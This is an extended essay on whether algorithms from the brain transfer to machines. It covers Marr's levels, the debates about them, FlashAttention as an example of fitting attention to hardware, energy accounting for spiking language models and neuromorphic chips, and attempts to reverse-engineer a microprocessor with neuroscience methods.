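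Hassabis and colleagues also thought neuroscience could validate techniques engineers already have. If an algorithm performs disappointingly in a machine but turns out to be central to the brain, they reasoned, more engineering work on it is probably worthwhile. This inference is good if the brain uses the algorithm because the problem calls for it, but if the brain uses it because neurons happen to run it efficiently, a different algorithm may work better on a chip.

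### The cost of running an algorithm

Marr and Poggio had allowed for this difference when they wrote that algorithms depend on the available mechanisms as well as the problem. Marr applied the point to stereo vision in his August 1976 paper. He considered the computation well defined but didn't know which mechanisms the brain had for it, or whether eye movements played a critical role. He therefore left open whether the brain used the cooperative network or a serial procedure that scans the images.

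The cooperative network suits neurons better than a serial computer because a brain could update all the cells at once. An image of 100 by 100 points with seven possible disparities needs 70,000 cells. If each has about 30 neighbours, one round takes about 2 million additions and 14 rounds take about 30 million. A serial computer doing a million additions a second, one at a time, would need about half a minute. A modern graphics chip, which performs trillions of operations a second in parallel, could finish in less than a thousandth of a second, making the procedure practical without any change in the theory behind it.

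*Complexity Level Analysis Revisited* reviews 30 years of research on whether proposed solutions to vision fit the brain's fixed resources. Engineers who borrow from the brain likewise need to check that a solution fits their chips, where the limiting resource is often the capacity to move data rather than arithmetic.

### FlashAttention

Attention is the operation that lets each token in a language model use information from other tokens. Hassabis and colleagues credit neuroscience with partly inspiring such mechanisms. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, took nothing further from neuroscience, but it is an unusually clear example of fitting a procedure to hardware without changing the function it computes.

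For each token, a model computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query $q_i$ of token $i$ with the key $k_j$ of token $j$ to get a score, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the lists. The output for token $i$ is an average of the values, in which higher scores get more weight:

$$o_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}\, v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}.$$

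The standard procedure follows the formula one stage at a time. It computes the score for every pair of tokens, turns all the scores into weights, and then averages the values. For a text of 8,192 tokens, the table of scores has 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864 entries per head. At two bytes per entry, that is 134 megabytes per head, or about 4.3 gigabytes for a layer with 32 heads running in parallel.

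A graphics chip has a large main memory and much smaller, faster memories beside its arithmetic units. On the Nvidia A100, which Dao and colleagues used for most of their tests, each of the 108 processors has 192 kilobytes of fast memory. The table for one head is nearly 700 times that size. The standard procedure therefore writes the table to main memory and reads it back to compute the weights. It then writes the weights to main memory and reads them back to average the values, leaving the arithmetic units idle for much of this time.

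FlashAttention never stores the full table of scores. It loads a block of keys and values into fast memory, computes the scores for that block, adds their contribution to running totals, and discards the scores. This works because one can calculate a weighted average in pieces. Suppose a token attends to four others, whose weights $e^{s}$ are 1, 3, 4 and 2 and whose values are 10, 20, 30 and 40. The standard procedure sums all four at once. The weights total 10 and the weighted values total 10 + 60 + 120 + 80 = 270, so the average is 27. FlashAttention could take the first two tokens and keep only two totals, 4 for the weights and 70 for the weighted values. The other two tokens add 6 and 200, which again gives 270/10 = 27.

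There is one complication. Exponentials quickly become too large for the chip's number format, so the standard procedure first subtracts the largest score in the row from all the others, which doesn't affect the average. FlashAttention hasn't seen the whole row yet. It subtracts the largest score so far, $m$, and rescales its totals whenever a new block raises the maximum to $m'$:

$$\ell \leftarrow e^{m-m'}\ell + \sum_{j} e^{s_j-m'}, \qquad a \leftarrow e^{m-m'}a + \sum_{j} e^{s_j-m'}\,v_j.$$

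The sums run over the new block. After the last block, the output is $a/\ell$, the same as in the standard procedure apart from rounding.

During training, FlashAttention also recomputes scores that the standard procedure saves. In one of Dao and colleagues' tests, on a medium-sized version of the language model GPT-2, it did 13% more arithmetic than standard attention but moved about a ninth as much data and finished nearly six times as fast. Comparing the two procedures only by their number of multiplications would have favored the slower one.

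An algorithm borrowed from a brain may also need to be reworked for new hardware. Its order of operations suits neurons, which store information largely in the synapses that use it, whereas a graphics chip keeps most of its memory apart from its arithmetic units. Engineers lose nothing if they can reorder the operations without changing the function, as Dao and colleagues did. But if the more efficient version computes something slightly different, they have to find out whether the difference matters.

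### Does a brain have an algorithm to borrow?

The argument for transfer depends on the assumption that a brain's algorithm can be separated from its tissue. Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski questioned this assumption in *Perspectives on Cognitive Neuroscience* (1988). They pointed out that the brain has many levels of organization, from molecules and synapses through neurons and networks to whole systems, so there is no single level of implementation. They also objected that an algorithm's formal independence from hardware doesn't mean researchers can discover the brain's algorithms without studying its neurons.

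Churchland and Sejnowski's point about organization is compatible with Marr's scheme, because a level of organization is a scale of parts and a level of analysis is a kind of question. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* warns that people often conflate the two. *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, a philosophy blog post, replies to Churchland and Sejnowski that one can ask all three of Marr's questions at any level of organization. One could ask them about a single synapse, for example. Their point about discovery seems right, and it means that people who want to borrow ideas from brains need neuroscientists and can't expect to deduce everything from the problem. But the argument for transfer doesn't depend on how anyone finds an algorithm.

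Pillow, who taught the levels enthusiastically for years before changing his mind, goes further. He accuses Marr of favouring the computational level at the expense of the other two. Marr's writings support the charge, since in 1976 he called that level the most neglected and "also the most important". In Pillow's view, starting from the computation works for easy problems, such as locating a sound, but fails for hard ones, such as recognizing objects. He calls zero-crossings and the 2½-D sketch, which learning from large datasets has overtaken, dead ends of computer vision. Meanwhile, experimenters discovered two things that nobody had predicted by analysing the problem: grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around, and hippocampal replay, in which a brain repeats patterns of activity from earlier experience.

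This is a good objection to always starting at the computational level. It weakens the case for transfer less, because a discovery made by studying brain tissue still has to be turned into a procedure before anyone can program it. To use replay, for example, a programmer must decide what to store, when to replay it and what it should change, which are all questions about the algorithm.

A more serious doubt is whether the levels can be separated in brains as they can in computers. Computer science students learn the problem of sorting a list, then compare algorithms for it, such as quicksort and bubble sort, any of which can run on any ordinary computer. Pillow doubts that brains can be studied this way. He quotes the neuroscientist Tony Movshon, who said that separating algorithm from implementation is "anathema" to a connectionist, someone who thinks that the connections are the computation.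 Pillow adds that a deep network's abilities often depend on its architecture and learning rule.

Chirimuuta (2022), in *Artifacts and levels of abstraction*, gives a reason to expect brains to differ from computers. Marr explained his levels with a cash register before applying them to brains. Drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, she argues that the levels correspond to the stages of an engineering project, in which people decide what a machine should do, work out in the abstract how it could do it, and then build it. A computer's designers kept the parts that process information separate from those that only hold the machine together, but nobody did this for the brain, where the chemistry that keeps a cell alive may also affect what it signals.

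Herbert Simon argued that evolution would produce separable parts, and illustrated this with a story about two watchmakers. Suppose a watch has 1,000 parts, the watchmaker has a 1% chance of being interrupted while adding each one, and an unfinished assembly falls apart when put down. A watchmaker who has to add all 1,000 parts in one go will succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. One who first builds stable assemblies of ten parts will complete about nine in ten of those assemblies. Simon concluded that complex organisms must have evolved from stable components, which scientists can study more or less separately.

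Chirimuuta replies that evolution also reuses old parts for new purposes, so parts end up with several functions and influence one another across every scale. A description in separate levels may then leave out much of what makes the brain work.

If Chirimuuta is right, an algorithm extracted from a brain is probably a simplification. This is a bigger problem for a neuroscientist than for an engineer, who can use a simplification if it works, and she accepts that it may not matter for a range of "predictive and technical purposes". But it weakens a common reason for optimism about transfer, because a brain's success at a task is little evidence for an algorithm that omits much of how the brain does it.

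Bechtel and Shagrir defend the separation by pointing to designs that work in many materials. In one, X inhibits Y and Y inhibits X. Whichever is active keeps the other inactive, so the pair has two stable states. This design is common in gene regulatory networks, and John Tyson and colleagues found that their model of it behaves as a switch over a broad range of parameter values. The switch needs a strong input to turn on and turns off only when the input falls much lower. Electronic engineers make memory cells by connecting two logic gates in the same way. One can work out that the design has two stable states without knowing whether it is made of genes, neurons or transistors.

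The example also helps with Movshon's point. Even if the connections are the computation, the same pattern of connections can exist in more than one material. A deep network is such a pattern, and its connections exist only as numbers in a computer's memory.

The defence also doesn't require a brain organised in separate layers. Zednik, in *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science*, treats Marr's levels as questions about a single mechanism, and the question at the implementation level is where in the mechanism each operation takes place. Bechtel, who defended the levels with Shagrir, later co-wrote the work on tangled control in organisms that Chirimuuta cites against them. His positions are consistent if the levels separate questions about an organism rather than parts of it. Bechtel and Shagrir also concede that some algorithms can't be implemented with the components available, and that many features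 of behaviour result from details of the implementation.

### Too many algorithms for one computation

The psychologist Bradley Love has a different complaint. In *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain* (2015), he argues that computational-level theories that explain behaviour as the best possible response to a task are too easy to adjust. If people don't behave as such a theory predicts, the theorist can revise its assumptions about their goals or environment until its predictions fit. Natural selection was also constrained by the energy and time a mechanism uses and by the genes available. A theory based only on the task and the environment leaves out these constraints.

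Love recommends starting in the middle, with models of the algorithm, and testing them against both behaviour and brain activity. He describes a decades-long debate among psychologists about whether people learn a category by remembering individual examples or by forming a single prototype, such as a typical bird. Both kinds of model fitted people's choices very well in a classic experiment, so they could not be distinguished by behaviour alone. Mack, Preston and Love compared the models' changing internal states with brain activity during the same task, and the activity matched the example-based model better.

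Two such models can differ in ways that matter for transfer even when their answers agree. A machine that stores every example needs more memory as it learns, while one that keeps a prototype for each category does not. An engineer who borrows only the computational description has to choose between these methods again, with different trade-offs from the brain's.

Bechtel and Shagrir's reading of Marr partly answers Love. On their account, a computational theory has to explain why a computation suits the physical world, which rules out many alternatives. For example, the brainstem circuit must integrate because multiplying or factorizing velocities wouldn't put the eyes in the right place. But they admit that Marr was too optimistic in thinking that such constraints are always apparent. The constraints are much harder to identify for tasks like recognizing a friend's face or understanding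 a sentence.

Máté Lengyel defended Marr's levels against Pillow in a live debate at a 2019 symposium. Lengyel (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are useful as a framework for neuroscience*, explains why he still finds them valuable, and Mueller and Palmer, in *Towards a Computational Model of Reality*, describe his position as pluralistic and building on Marr's insight. Lengyel and Pillow may not disagree much. Pillow says he doesn't want to discard the levels, only to stop treating them as neuroscience's default framework. Love grants that they can help researchers be clear about what they are contributing, which is all that using them to plan a transfer requires.

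### Poggio's judgement of deep learning

Requiring a computational theory first has a drawback, and Poggio's view of deep learning is a good test of that requirement. In May 2012, Poggio dismissed deep networks as a probable distraction, quoting an objection Marr made in 1975. Marr said the main unresolved issue for a theory of neural networks was "what functions you want implemented, and why". He considered a theory without an answer worthless unless it was closely tied to the anatomy and physiology of some part of the brain and made unexpected, testable predictions.

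A few months later, AlexNet won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet's designers could answer the first half of Marr's question, because they wanted a function from photographs to labels. But they had no theory of which facts about the visual world made that function learnable, or of why this network learned it so well.

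Poggio was choosing theories for understanding how brains learn, and he made no forecast about contests. He acknowledged in the same paper that layered learning systems already did better in several engineering applications. This puzzled him because learning theory offered no general argument for having many layers. His theory of the visual cortex was an attempt to supply one. He had noticed the evidence but gave it less weight because the theory was missing, a rule that would have led an engineer to delay using layered systems.

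The idea of processing images in successive layers came partly from the brain. Hassabis and colleagues trace operations in convolutional networks to recordings from single cells in the visual cortex, and the networks' layered organization to that of the cortex. Engineers transferred these features successfully without a computational theory of object recognition, so a successful transfer does not require such a theory. A theory still helps predict where a transfer will fail, which engineers otherwise have to learn by trial and error.

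### Conditions for a transfer

The conditions are stricter the further down the levels the borrowed idea lies. A computational idea should transfer if:

- the machine needs the same kind of output from the same kind of input;
- the facts that make the problem solvable for the brain also hold where the machine will work.

Neither condition depends on hardware. The continuity rule for stereo vision should help a robot in a warehouse full of boxes, whatever chip it uses, but should help less with picking fruit among thin twigs, because depth there jumps at almost every point.

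An algorithm should transfer if the computation does and three more conditions hold:

- someone can write the algorithm out without gaps, including what it stores and in what order it works;
- the machine can perform every operation that the algorithm needs, or a good enough substitute;
- on a task of realistic size, it does better for its cost than the best known alternative.

An algorithm's running time depends on moving data as well as on arithmetic, as FlashAttention shows. It also depends on the hardware, so an algorithm that failed on one generation of chips may be worth trying again on a later one.

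A biological mechanism is worth copying only if the algorithm needs its function and the computer has no equally good way to perform it. Usually the computer does have one. For example, a stored number can replace the brainstem circuit that holds an eye position, and an offset in memory can replace a delay in a nerve fibre. Copying the physical form makes more sense on hardware whose constraints resemble those of neurons, such as the neuromorphic chips that run spiking networks.

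Researchers can also mistake part of the algorithm for upkeep. Biologists long thought that glia, the numerous brain cells that don't fire spikes, supported neurons but took no part in cognition. According to Chirimuuta, that no longer appears to be true, although glia have been hard to fit into a theory of what the brain computes. If a borrowed algorithm turns out to depend on what glia do, the machine will have to do the same job, but it can do so without glia.

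## First step: check that the machine has the brain's problem

Transferring an idea from the brain begins with stating the problem that a biological process solves, without including the process itself. "Neurons have to spike" describes a solution. The problem is roughly how to send a signal intact down a thin fibre, up to a metre long in people, using little energy. Spikes work because they regenerate along the fibre, whereas an ordinary voltage would fade within a few millimetres.

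A full statement of the problem gives the input, the output, what makes an output good, and the limits on time, energy, space, parts and data. The limits are easy to overlook, and they are where machines differ most from brains. One test is to imagine removing each limit from the brain in turn. If the brain's solution would then have no advantage, there is no reason to copy it in a machine without that limit. A machine may also have the same problem but already include a solution. For example, chips, like brains, need their signals to arrive intact, and every logic gate already restores the bits that pass through it to full strength.

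### Limits that bind brains and machines differently

The human brain uses about as much power as a lightbulb, as Riaz notes in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, and animals have to find the energy to run their brains as food. Data centres pay for electricity but can buy a great deal of it, while a hearing aid has a tiny battery and so faces nearly as tight an energy limit as an animal. Energy-saving ideas from the brain should therefore transfer to small devices first.

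Neurons are also slow and noisy. They rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, and many synapses often fail to release neurotransmitter when a spike arrives. People recognise objects in a fraction of a second, which leaves time for perhaps a hundred sequential steps, so the brain has to work in parallel. A digital chip takes over a billion steps a second and almost never makes an error. If a brain circuit uses many cells to average out noise, copying all of them on a digital chip would waste computation. Copying them makes more sense on an analog chip with mismatched transistors, like the one Mahowald and Delbrück built for stereo vision.

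Wiring takes up much of the brain's volume, and long fibres also delay signals, so most connections are short. In a program, a link between two units takes one stored weight, however far apart they are. A brain layout that only saves wire is therefore useless in software, but one that also suits the data may be useful. For example, convolutional networks connect each unit to a small patch of the image because neighbouring points in an image tend to be related.

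A person learns from a single lifetime of experience, which includes well under a billion words by adulthood. *SpikingBrain* (2025) started from Qwen2.5, a language model already trained on 18 trillion tokens. Methods that help brains learn from little data are most useful where data is scarce, as in robotics, and may not help a model that has plenty.

Finally, no brain can copy another brain's synapses. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SpikingBrain2.0*, made a brain-inspired spiking language model by copying most of its weights from an ordinary one, Qwen3-4B, and training it on 14 billion more tokens before fine-tuning. Copying weakens the case for borrowing the brain's methods of lifelong learning, because a company can duplicate a trained model a million times and restore a backup if further training causes catastrophic forgetting. Those methods matter more for a machine that has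 to learn on its own after it leaves the laboratory.

### How a spiking neuron works

Spiking networks are a good test of all this, because their designers copy a feature of neurons that ordinary deep networks leave out. Most use some version of a rule called integrate-and-fire. Time runs in steps, and at each step the neuron does the following:

1. It adds up the weights of the inputs that have just spiked.
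2. It adds the result to a running total, called the membrane potential.
3. It compares the total with a threshold.
4. If the total has reached the threshold, it fires a spike and resets by subtracting the threshold from the total. Otherwise it sends nothing.

Suppose the threshold is 10 and the inputs add 4 at every step. The total goes to 4, then 8, then 12, so the neuron fires and keeps the remaining 2. The total then goes to 6 and 10, and the neuron fires again. Two spikes in five steps is a rate of 0.4, which equals the input divided by the threshold. The match isn't always exact. An input of 5 should give a rate of 0.5, but it also produces two spikes in five steps, because the number of spikes must be whole.

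In the leaky version, which is closer to biology, the total also shrinks a little at every step, so old inputs count for less.

### Three claims about spikes

People defend spiking networks with three claims that are easy to confuse: that spikes save energy, that spike timing carries information, and that intelligence needs spikes. The energy claim is about implementation. The timing claim is about representation, so it belongs to the algorithmic level. The intelligence claim is much stronger than either, because it implies that nothing without spikes could do the same computation.

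Little supports that claim. Today's leading language models don't spike. Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, proved that an ordinary unit can exactly match the spike count of an integrate-and-fire neuron that doesn't leak, as long as each step's input stays between zero and the threshold. Over $T$ steps the neuron has $T+1$ possible counts, so the ordinary unit needs $\lceil \log_2(T+1) \rceil$ bits, or 3 bits for the five-step neuron above. Real neurons do more than integrate and fire. But if a machine turned out to need some of that extra behaviour, someone would still have to show that only spikes can provide it.

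Spike timing carries information in parts of the brain, such as the circuits that locate a sound from timing differences of less than a millisecond. It can also carry information in a machine. *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (Zhao, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) uses the time of a single spike to represent a number. A spike before the middle of a time window represents a positive number, a later one represents a negative number, and the distance from the middle gives the size. If the middle is at 50 milliseconds, a spike at 30 milliseconds represents 20 and a spike at 60 milliseconds represents −10.

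Their largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 49.5% on eight language tests, compared with 51.6% for the same-sized GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The comparison probably favors the spiking model, because it trained on a newer collection of educational web pages. On one of the tests, predicting the last word of a passage, it scored 39.4%, compared with GPT-2's 51.2%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower score to small rounding errors in spike times, which build up over a long text. Timing seems able to represent most of what a language model needs, with some loss of precision. But a computer can store 20 or −10 directly, so the case for using timing in a machine depends on whether it saves energy.

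### Counting additions

A conventional unit pays for one multiply-and-add per input. A spike always has the value 1, so a spiking unit only has to add the weight, once per spike. If an input spikes $n$ times over the whole time window, the spiking unit uses less energy when

$$n \, E_{\text{add}} < E_{\text{multiply-add}}.$$

The break-even number of spikes is the ratio of the two energies. *Enabling Spike-based Backpropagation for Training Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2019) gives these energies for 32-bit numbers, and *SpikingBrain* gives them for 8-bit integers. Both sets of figures are for an older generation of chips and are in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule.

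| Number format | Multiply-and-add | Addition | Break-even spikes per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 4.6 pJ | 0.9 pJ | 5.1 |
| 32-bit integer | 3.2 pJ | 0.1 pJ | 32 |
| 8-bit integer | 0.23 pJ | 0.03 pJ | 7.7 |

By this count, spiking appears to save a lot of energy. The 7-billion-parameter SpikingBrain model averages 1.13 spikes per input, which uses 0.034 pJ, or 85% less than an 8-bit multiply-and-add. Its developers also report a saving of 97.7%, but that is relative to 16-bit floating-point arithmetic at 1.5 pJ. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would save 85% without any spikes.

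The count is also biased against conventional chips because it includes inputs that equal zero, which these chips can skip. If 80% of inputs are zero, the 8-bit break-even point falls from 7.7 spikes per input to about 1.5.

### Adding the cost of moving data

A chip also has to fetch weights from memory and carry signals between its parts, which often takes more energy than the arithmetic. Yan and colleagues built a model that includes this energy. They compared each spiking network with a conventional network that had the same structure and weights, and just enough bits per signal to match the spike counts.

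An addition on a typical neuromorphic chip takes an estimated 0.05 picojoules (pJ). Sending a spike to a neighbouring core takes 3 pJ, based on measurements of Intel's Loihi chip. Spikes take a lot of energy to send because each one travels separately and needs its own address and routing. A conventional network can send its numbers in a steady stream, using 0.25 pJ per bit.

With a window of five steps, the conventional twin sends one 3-bit number per input, which uses 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 pJ. At 3 pJ per spike, the spiking network uses the same amount of energy if it averages 0.25 spikes per input. Yan and colleagues' full calculation also includes the arithmetic, fetching the weights, and reading and writing each neuron's running total. This raises the threshold to about 0.29 spikes per input, so neurons can fire on no more than 5.7% of steps if the spiking network is to use no more energy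 than its twin.

That threshold assumes 4-bit weights, 4,096 inputs per neuron, and a twin in which 80% of signals are zero. If moving data takes 50% more or less energy, the threshold can fall anywhere between 3.4% and 10.8%. The same change in the energy used for arithmetic shifts it by at most 0.05 percentage points. The energy saved by replacing multiplications with additions, which is the usual argument for spikes, therefore has almost no effect on the threshold.

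Yan and colleagues then measured how often real networks fire and put the rates into their model. An image-recognition network called VGG16 fired on 7.1% of steps with a five-step window, and used 1.4 times as much energy as its twin at nearly the same accuracy. With three steps, the two used about the same energy. A spiking version of the language model Llama-2 7B, with 15 steps, used 3.8 times as much energy as its twin. Language models fire so often that sending every step in a steady stream uses less energy than sending separate spikes. The spiking version then sends 15 bits where its twin sends a 4-bit number, a ratio of 3.75.

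Not every study gets this result. *Spike-Aware Gradient-Based Mixed-Precision Quantization of Spiking Neural Networks for Vision Applications* (2026) simulated two specialised chips, both able to skip zeros, and found a 2.6- to 4.5-fold advantage for spiking image networks. This may partly be because the spiking chip, LoAS, uses less energy to move spikes. When Yan and colleagues assumed that moving a separate spike takes no more energy per bit than streaming data, spiking networks did better in all 12 of their VGG16 tests. But the advantage was always less than twofold, so the choice of conventional baseline probably matters too.

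### Spiking language models and neuromorphic chips

Recent spiking language models are nearly as accurate as their conventional counterparts, but their energy savings are hard to compare. The table includes *BiSpikCLM* (2026), a small model, and NSLLM. The energy result for NSLLM is from *SpikeMLLM* (2026), and its accuracy is from Zhao and colleagues' tests.

| Model and parameters | Accuracy | Energy or power | Compared with |
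|---|---|---|---|
| SpikingBrain, 7 billion | 68.8%, against 70.0% before adding spikes | 85% less energy for arithmetic | 8-bit arithmetic, calculated for ideal hardware |
| SpikingBrain2.0, 5 billion | 63.5%, against 63.9% before adding spikes and 65.9% for Qwen3-4B | 46.5% to 48.1% less power | An 8-bit circuit, in simulation |
| BiSpikCLM, 125 million | Over 93% of the baseline's accuracy | 9.43 millijoules, against 126.01 | A floating-point network, on a simulated chip |
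| NSLLM, 1.5 billion | 45.3% on easy science questions, against 51.1% for GPT-2 | 19.8 times the energy efficiency | A graphics chip, against a custom design on a programmable chip |

The SpikingBrain2.0 result uses the most demanding baseline in the table, a specialised 8-bit circuit. However, half the power means half the energy only if the spiking circuit finishes the job in the same time, and it takes in each number as a series of seven steps. BiSpikCLM's thirteenfold saving is measured against floating-point arithmetic, so much of it might disappear against an 8-bit network. Zhao and colleagues were more careful. They counted 0.8 spikes per neuron in their version of BERT, another older language model, against 1.2 and 3.2 in two earlier spiking versions, but warned that such counts leave out memory and don't show an advantage over ordinary networks.

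Results from physical chips pose a different problem because the hardware changes along with the method. According to *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026), another group ran a language model on several of Intel's Loihi 2 chips using up to ten times less energy than small graphics chips. But that model passed 16-bit numbers between its units instead of all-or-nothing spikes, so one-bit signals can't explain the saving.

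Neuromorphic hardware is also far less efficient than the brain. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Darwin Monkey, a Chinese machine that runs over two billion artificial neurons on about 2,000 watts. The brain runs about 86 billion neurons on about 20 watts, roughly 4,000 times less power per neuron.

Battery-powered sensors come closest to sharing the brain's energy problem. *Efficient and Robust Spiking Neural Networks for sEMG-Based Muscle Fatigue Detection* (2026) presents a network that detects tired muscles from electrical signals on the skin and could run continuously for about 57 hours. Spiking alone cut its estimated energy use by a factor of 1.9 to 5.1, and spiking combined with 3-bit or 4-bit weights cut it by a factor of 52 to 202. The conventional baseline used 32-bit arithmetic at 4.6 pJ per operation, so a conventional network with low-precision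 weights might have achieved much of the same saving. Neuroscience News' *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain's Emotion Waves* (2026) reports a similar result for a spiking chip that detects emotions from brain waves in 18 microseconds, using a fortieth of the energy of standard neural networks. That comparison also depends on how many bits the standard networks used.

### Signs of a mismatch

A method that helps only on special hardware may solve a problem that ordinary machines don't have. Graphics chips run on a fixed clock and gain little from computing only when a spike arrives. To run on them, SpikingBrain collapses all its time steps into one, which turns the spikes back into ordinary whole numbers. Pan and colleagues also made a separate version of SpikingBrain2.0 for graphics chips, which uses 8-bit floating-point numbers and no spikes. Their largest measured speed-up over Qwen3-4B at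 full precision was a tenfold cut in the wait for the first word of an answer to a 4-million-token text. That speed-up came from a form of attention that needs less computation, and it didn't depend on spikes either.

*SpikON* (2026), a system for training spiking networks, separates the contribution of its algorithm from that of its custom chip. The algorithm made an ordinary M4 graphics chip 1.9 times as energy-efficient at this training, while the algorithm and custom chip together were 11.5 times as efficient. A custom chip may be well worth designing for a medical sensor that sells in the millions, but the gain has to be large enough to justify the chip's cost, and it should be measured against the best conventional chip for the same job.

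Another sign is that the method loses its biological features as engineers make it practical. Pan and colleagues explain that conventional spiking neurons are poorly suited to large-scale training, so recent designs simplify how the neurons behave over time. In SpikingBrain2.0, a "spike" is a 1 in the binary form of a whole number. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so it becomes a spike, a silence and a spike. This is close to bit-serial arithmetic, which handles a number one binary digit at a time and dates back to early digital computers. Yan and colleagues also compared their rate-coded VGG16 networks with a bit-serial design, and the spiking version used about the same energy at best.

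Some machines have the brain's problem almost by definition, because they are built to simulate brain tissue. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'*, describes a chip for modelling brain structures in real time that stores and processes data in the same memory array.

A data centre running a language model shares a different part of the brain's problem, which is that moving information takes a lot of energy. IBM's NorthPole chip, which isn't strictly a spiking chip, places memory next to the circuits that compute, much as synapses store their strengths where the brain uses them. It is up to five times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's H100 at recognising images. For most large models, placing memory next to computation looks like a better idea to borrow than spiking.

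## Second step: recover the algorithm from what is known of the brain

Once a machine is found to share a problem with the brain, the next step is to find out how the brain solves it. Neuroscientists can record from neurons, silence them and map their connections, but they can't directly measure an algorithm. They also find it hard to check whether their usual ways of analysing such data lead to the right algorithm, because for most of the brain nobody knows what it is. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried these methods on a microprocessor, which engineers understand completely.

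### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. The Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Enthusiasts had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and traced the wiring between its 3,510 transistors. A simulation based on this map can run the original games, and it let Jonas and Kording read the state of every transistor at every moment. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours and simulated ten seconds of each, with nobody playing because the simulator was too slow.

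An engineer would explain that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers from small stores called registers. The adder is made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording tested how close the methods of neuroscience would bring them to this explanation.

For the lesion experiment, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. It stopped two games for another 200 and only one game for 186. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.) The transistors in the last group belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders, so it would be misleading to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". For example, a fault that affects only the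 addition of large numbers would not stop a game that starts up without adding them.

The other analyses also produced results that looked like findings about brains:

| Method | Result on the chip | Why it explained little |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several "types", including some that store a state and some that invert a signal | The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups don't reveal the instruction cycle |
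| Relating each transistor's switching to screen brightness | A few transistors with strong preferences for a particular brightness | None of the five examples shown has a direct role in setting the brightness |
| Measuring correlations among 64 transistors | Weak correlations between pairs but strong ones across the group, as in brains | Very simple interactions can produce this pattern |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms that differ between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
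| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | It also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently |
| Summarizing all 3,510 signals with six | Signals that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Knowing that these signals exist doesn't explain how the chip uses them |

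Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned much more from lesions if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. A better theory would also have helped, because someone who already suspects that a chip contains adders can look for them.

### How far the comparison holds

A brain is very different from a processor, as Jonas and Kording acknowledge. Neurons are noisy, come in hundreds of types, receive far more inputs than a transistor, and work in parallel. The brain evolved, while a small team designed the 6502 over a few years. But many of these differences should make the chip easier to understand, because it is small and deterministic, and experimenters can measure or change any part of it.

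Some differences make the brain easier to analyse than the 6502, though. The 6502 is a general-purpose machine that runs Donkey Kong or Pitfall depending on a program stored outside it. A circuit behind a fly's eye does much the same job for the animal's whole life, so its parts are probably more specialized. Jonas and Kording note that damage to a single fly neuron, H1, can markedly change the fly's behaviour. They also grant that measuring what single cells respond to most strongly may be easier to justify in brains, where areas seem to be more modular. Their results are therefore a stronger warning about brain regions with many uses than about a fly's early visual system.

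According to Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, if someone could isolate each module of the chip and record its outputs for every input, the wiring would show how the modules fit together. This method is hard to apply to the brain because nobody knows what its modules are, or whether it has a hierarchy like the chip's.

Jonas and Kording called their own use of the methods naïve. Neuroscientists usually have a hypothesis before they start recording, which raises the question of where the hypothesis comes from.

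### Gershman on theory and data

Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, argues that nobody can read computational principles off neural data without a prior theory. Running a data-analysis program first doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to interpret its output. In his view, the main limit is knowing what kind of structure to look for, and neuroscientists have often got that knowledge from other fields:

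- Information theory, which Claude Shannon developed for communication, led to the idea that neurons encode their inputs efficiently.
- Fourier analysis led to models in which the visual system separates coarse patterns from fine ones.
- Statistical mechanics, the physics of large numbers of particles, led to models of a memory as a stable state into which a network settles.
- Statistical decision theory led to models in which the brain adds up evidence until it has enough to decide.

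The last example shows how a theory can change the interpretation of a recording. Suppose someone has to judge whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right, and each glimpse is correct 60% of the time. Each glimpse of rightward motion multiplies the odds in favour of "right" by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each glimpse of leftward motion divides them by 1.5, so the person only needs to keep a running count of how far one direction leads the other. A lead of seven glimpses gives odds of about 17 to 1 and a lead of eight gives about 26 to 1, so anyone who wants to be 95% sure (19 to 1) should stop at eight. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out this kind of procedure in the 1940s for inspecting goods. Decades later, neuroscientists found neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys whose firing climbs during such a decision, and climbs faster when the motion is clearer. Wald's theory suggests that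 this rising activity is a running count of the evidence.

The theory also made it easier to assume, mistakenly, that the brain uses this area's signal to judge the dots. A theory can suggest what a signal means, but testing whether the brain uses it requires an intervention. In 2016, Leor Katz, Jacob Yates, Pillow and Alexander Huk temporarily inactivated the area and found that the monkeys judged the dots about as well as before. The neurons may reflect a count that some other part of the brain keeps.

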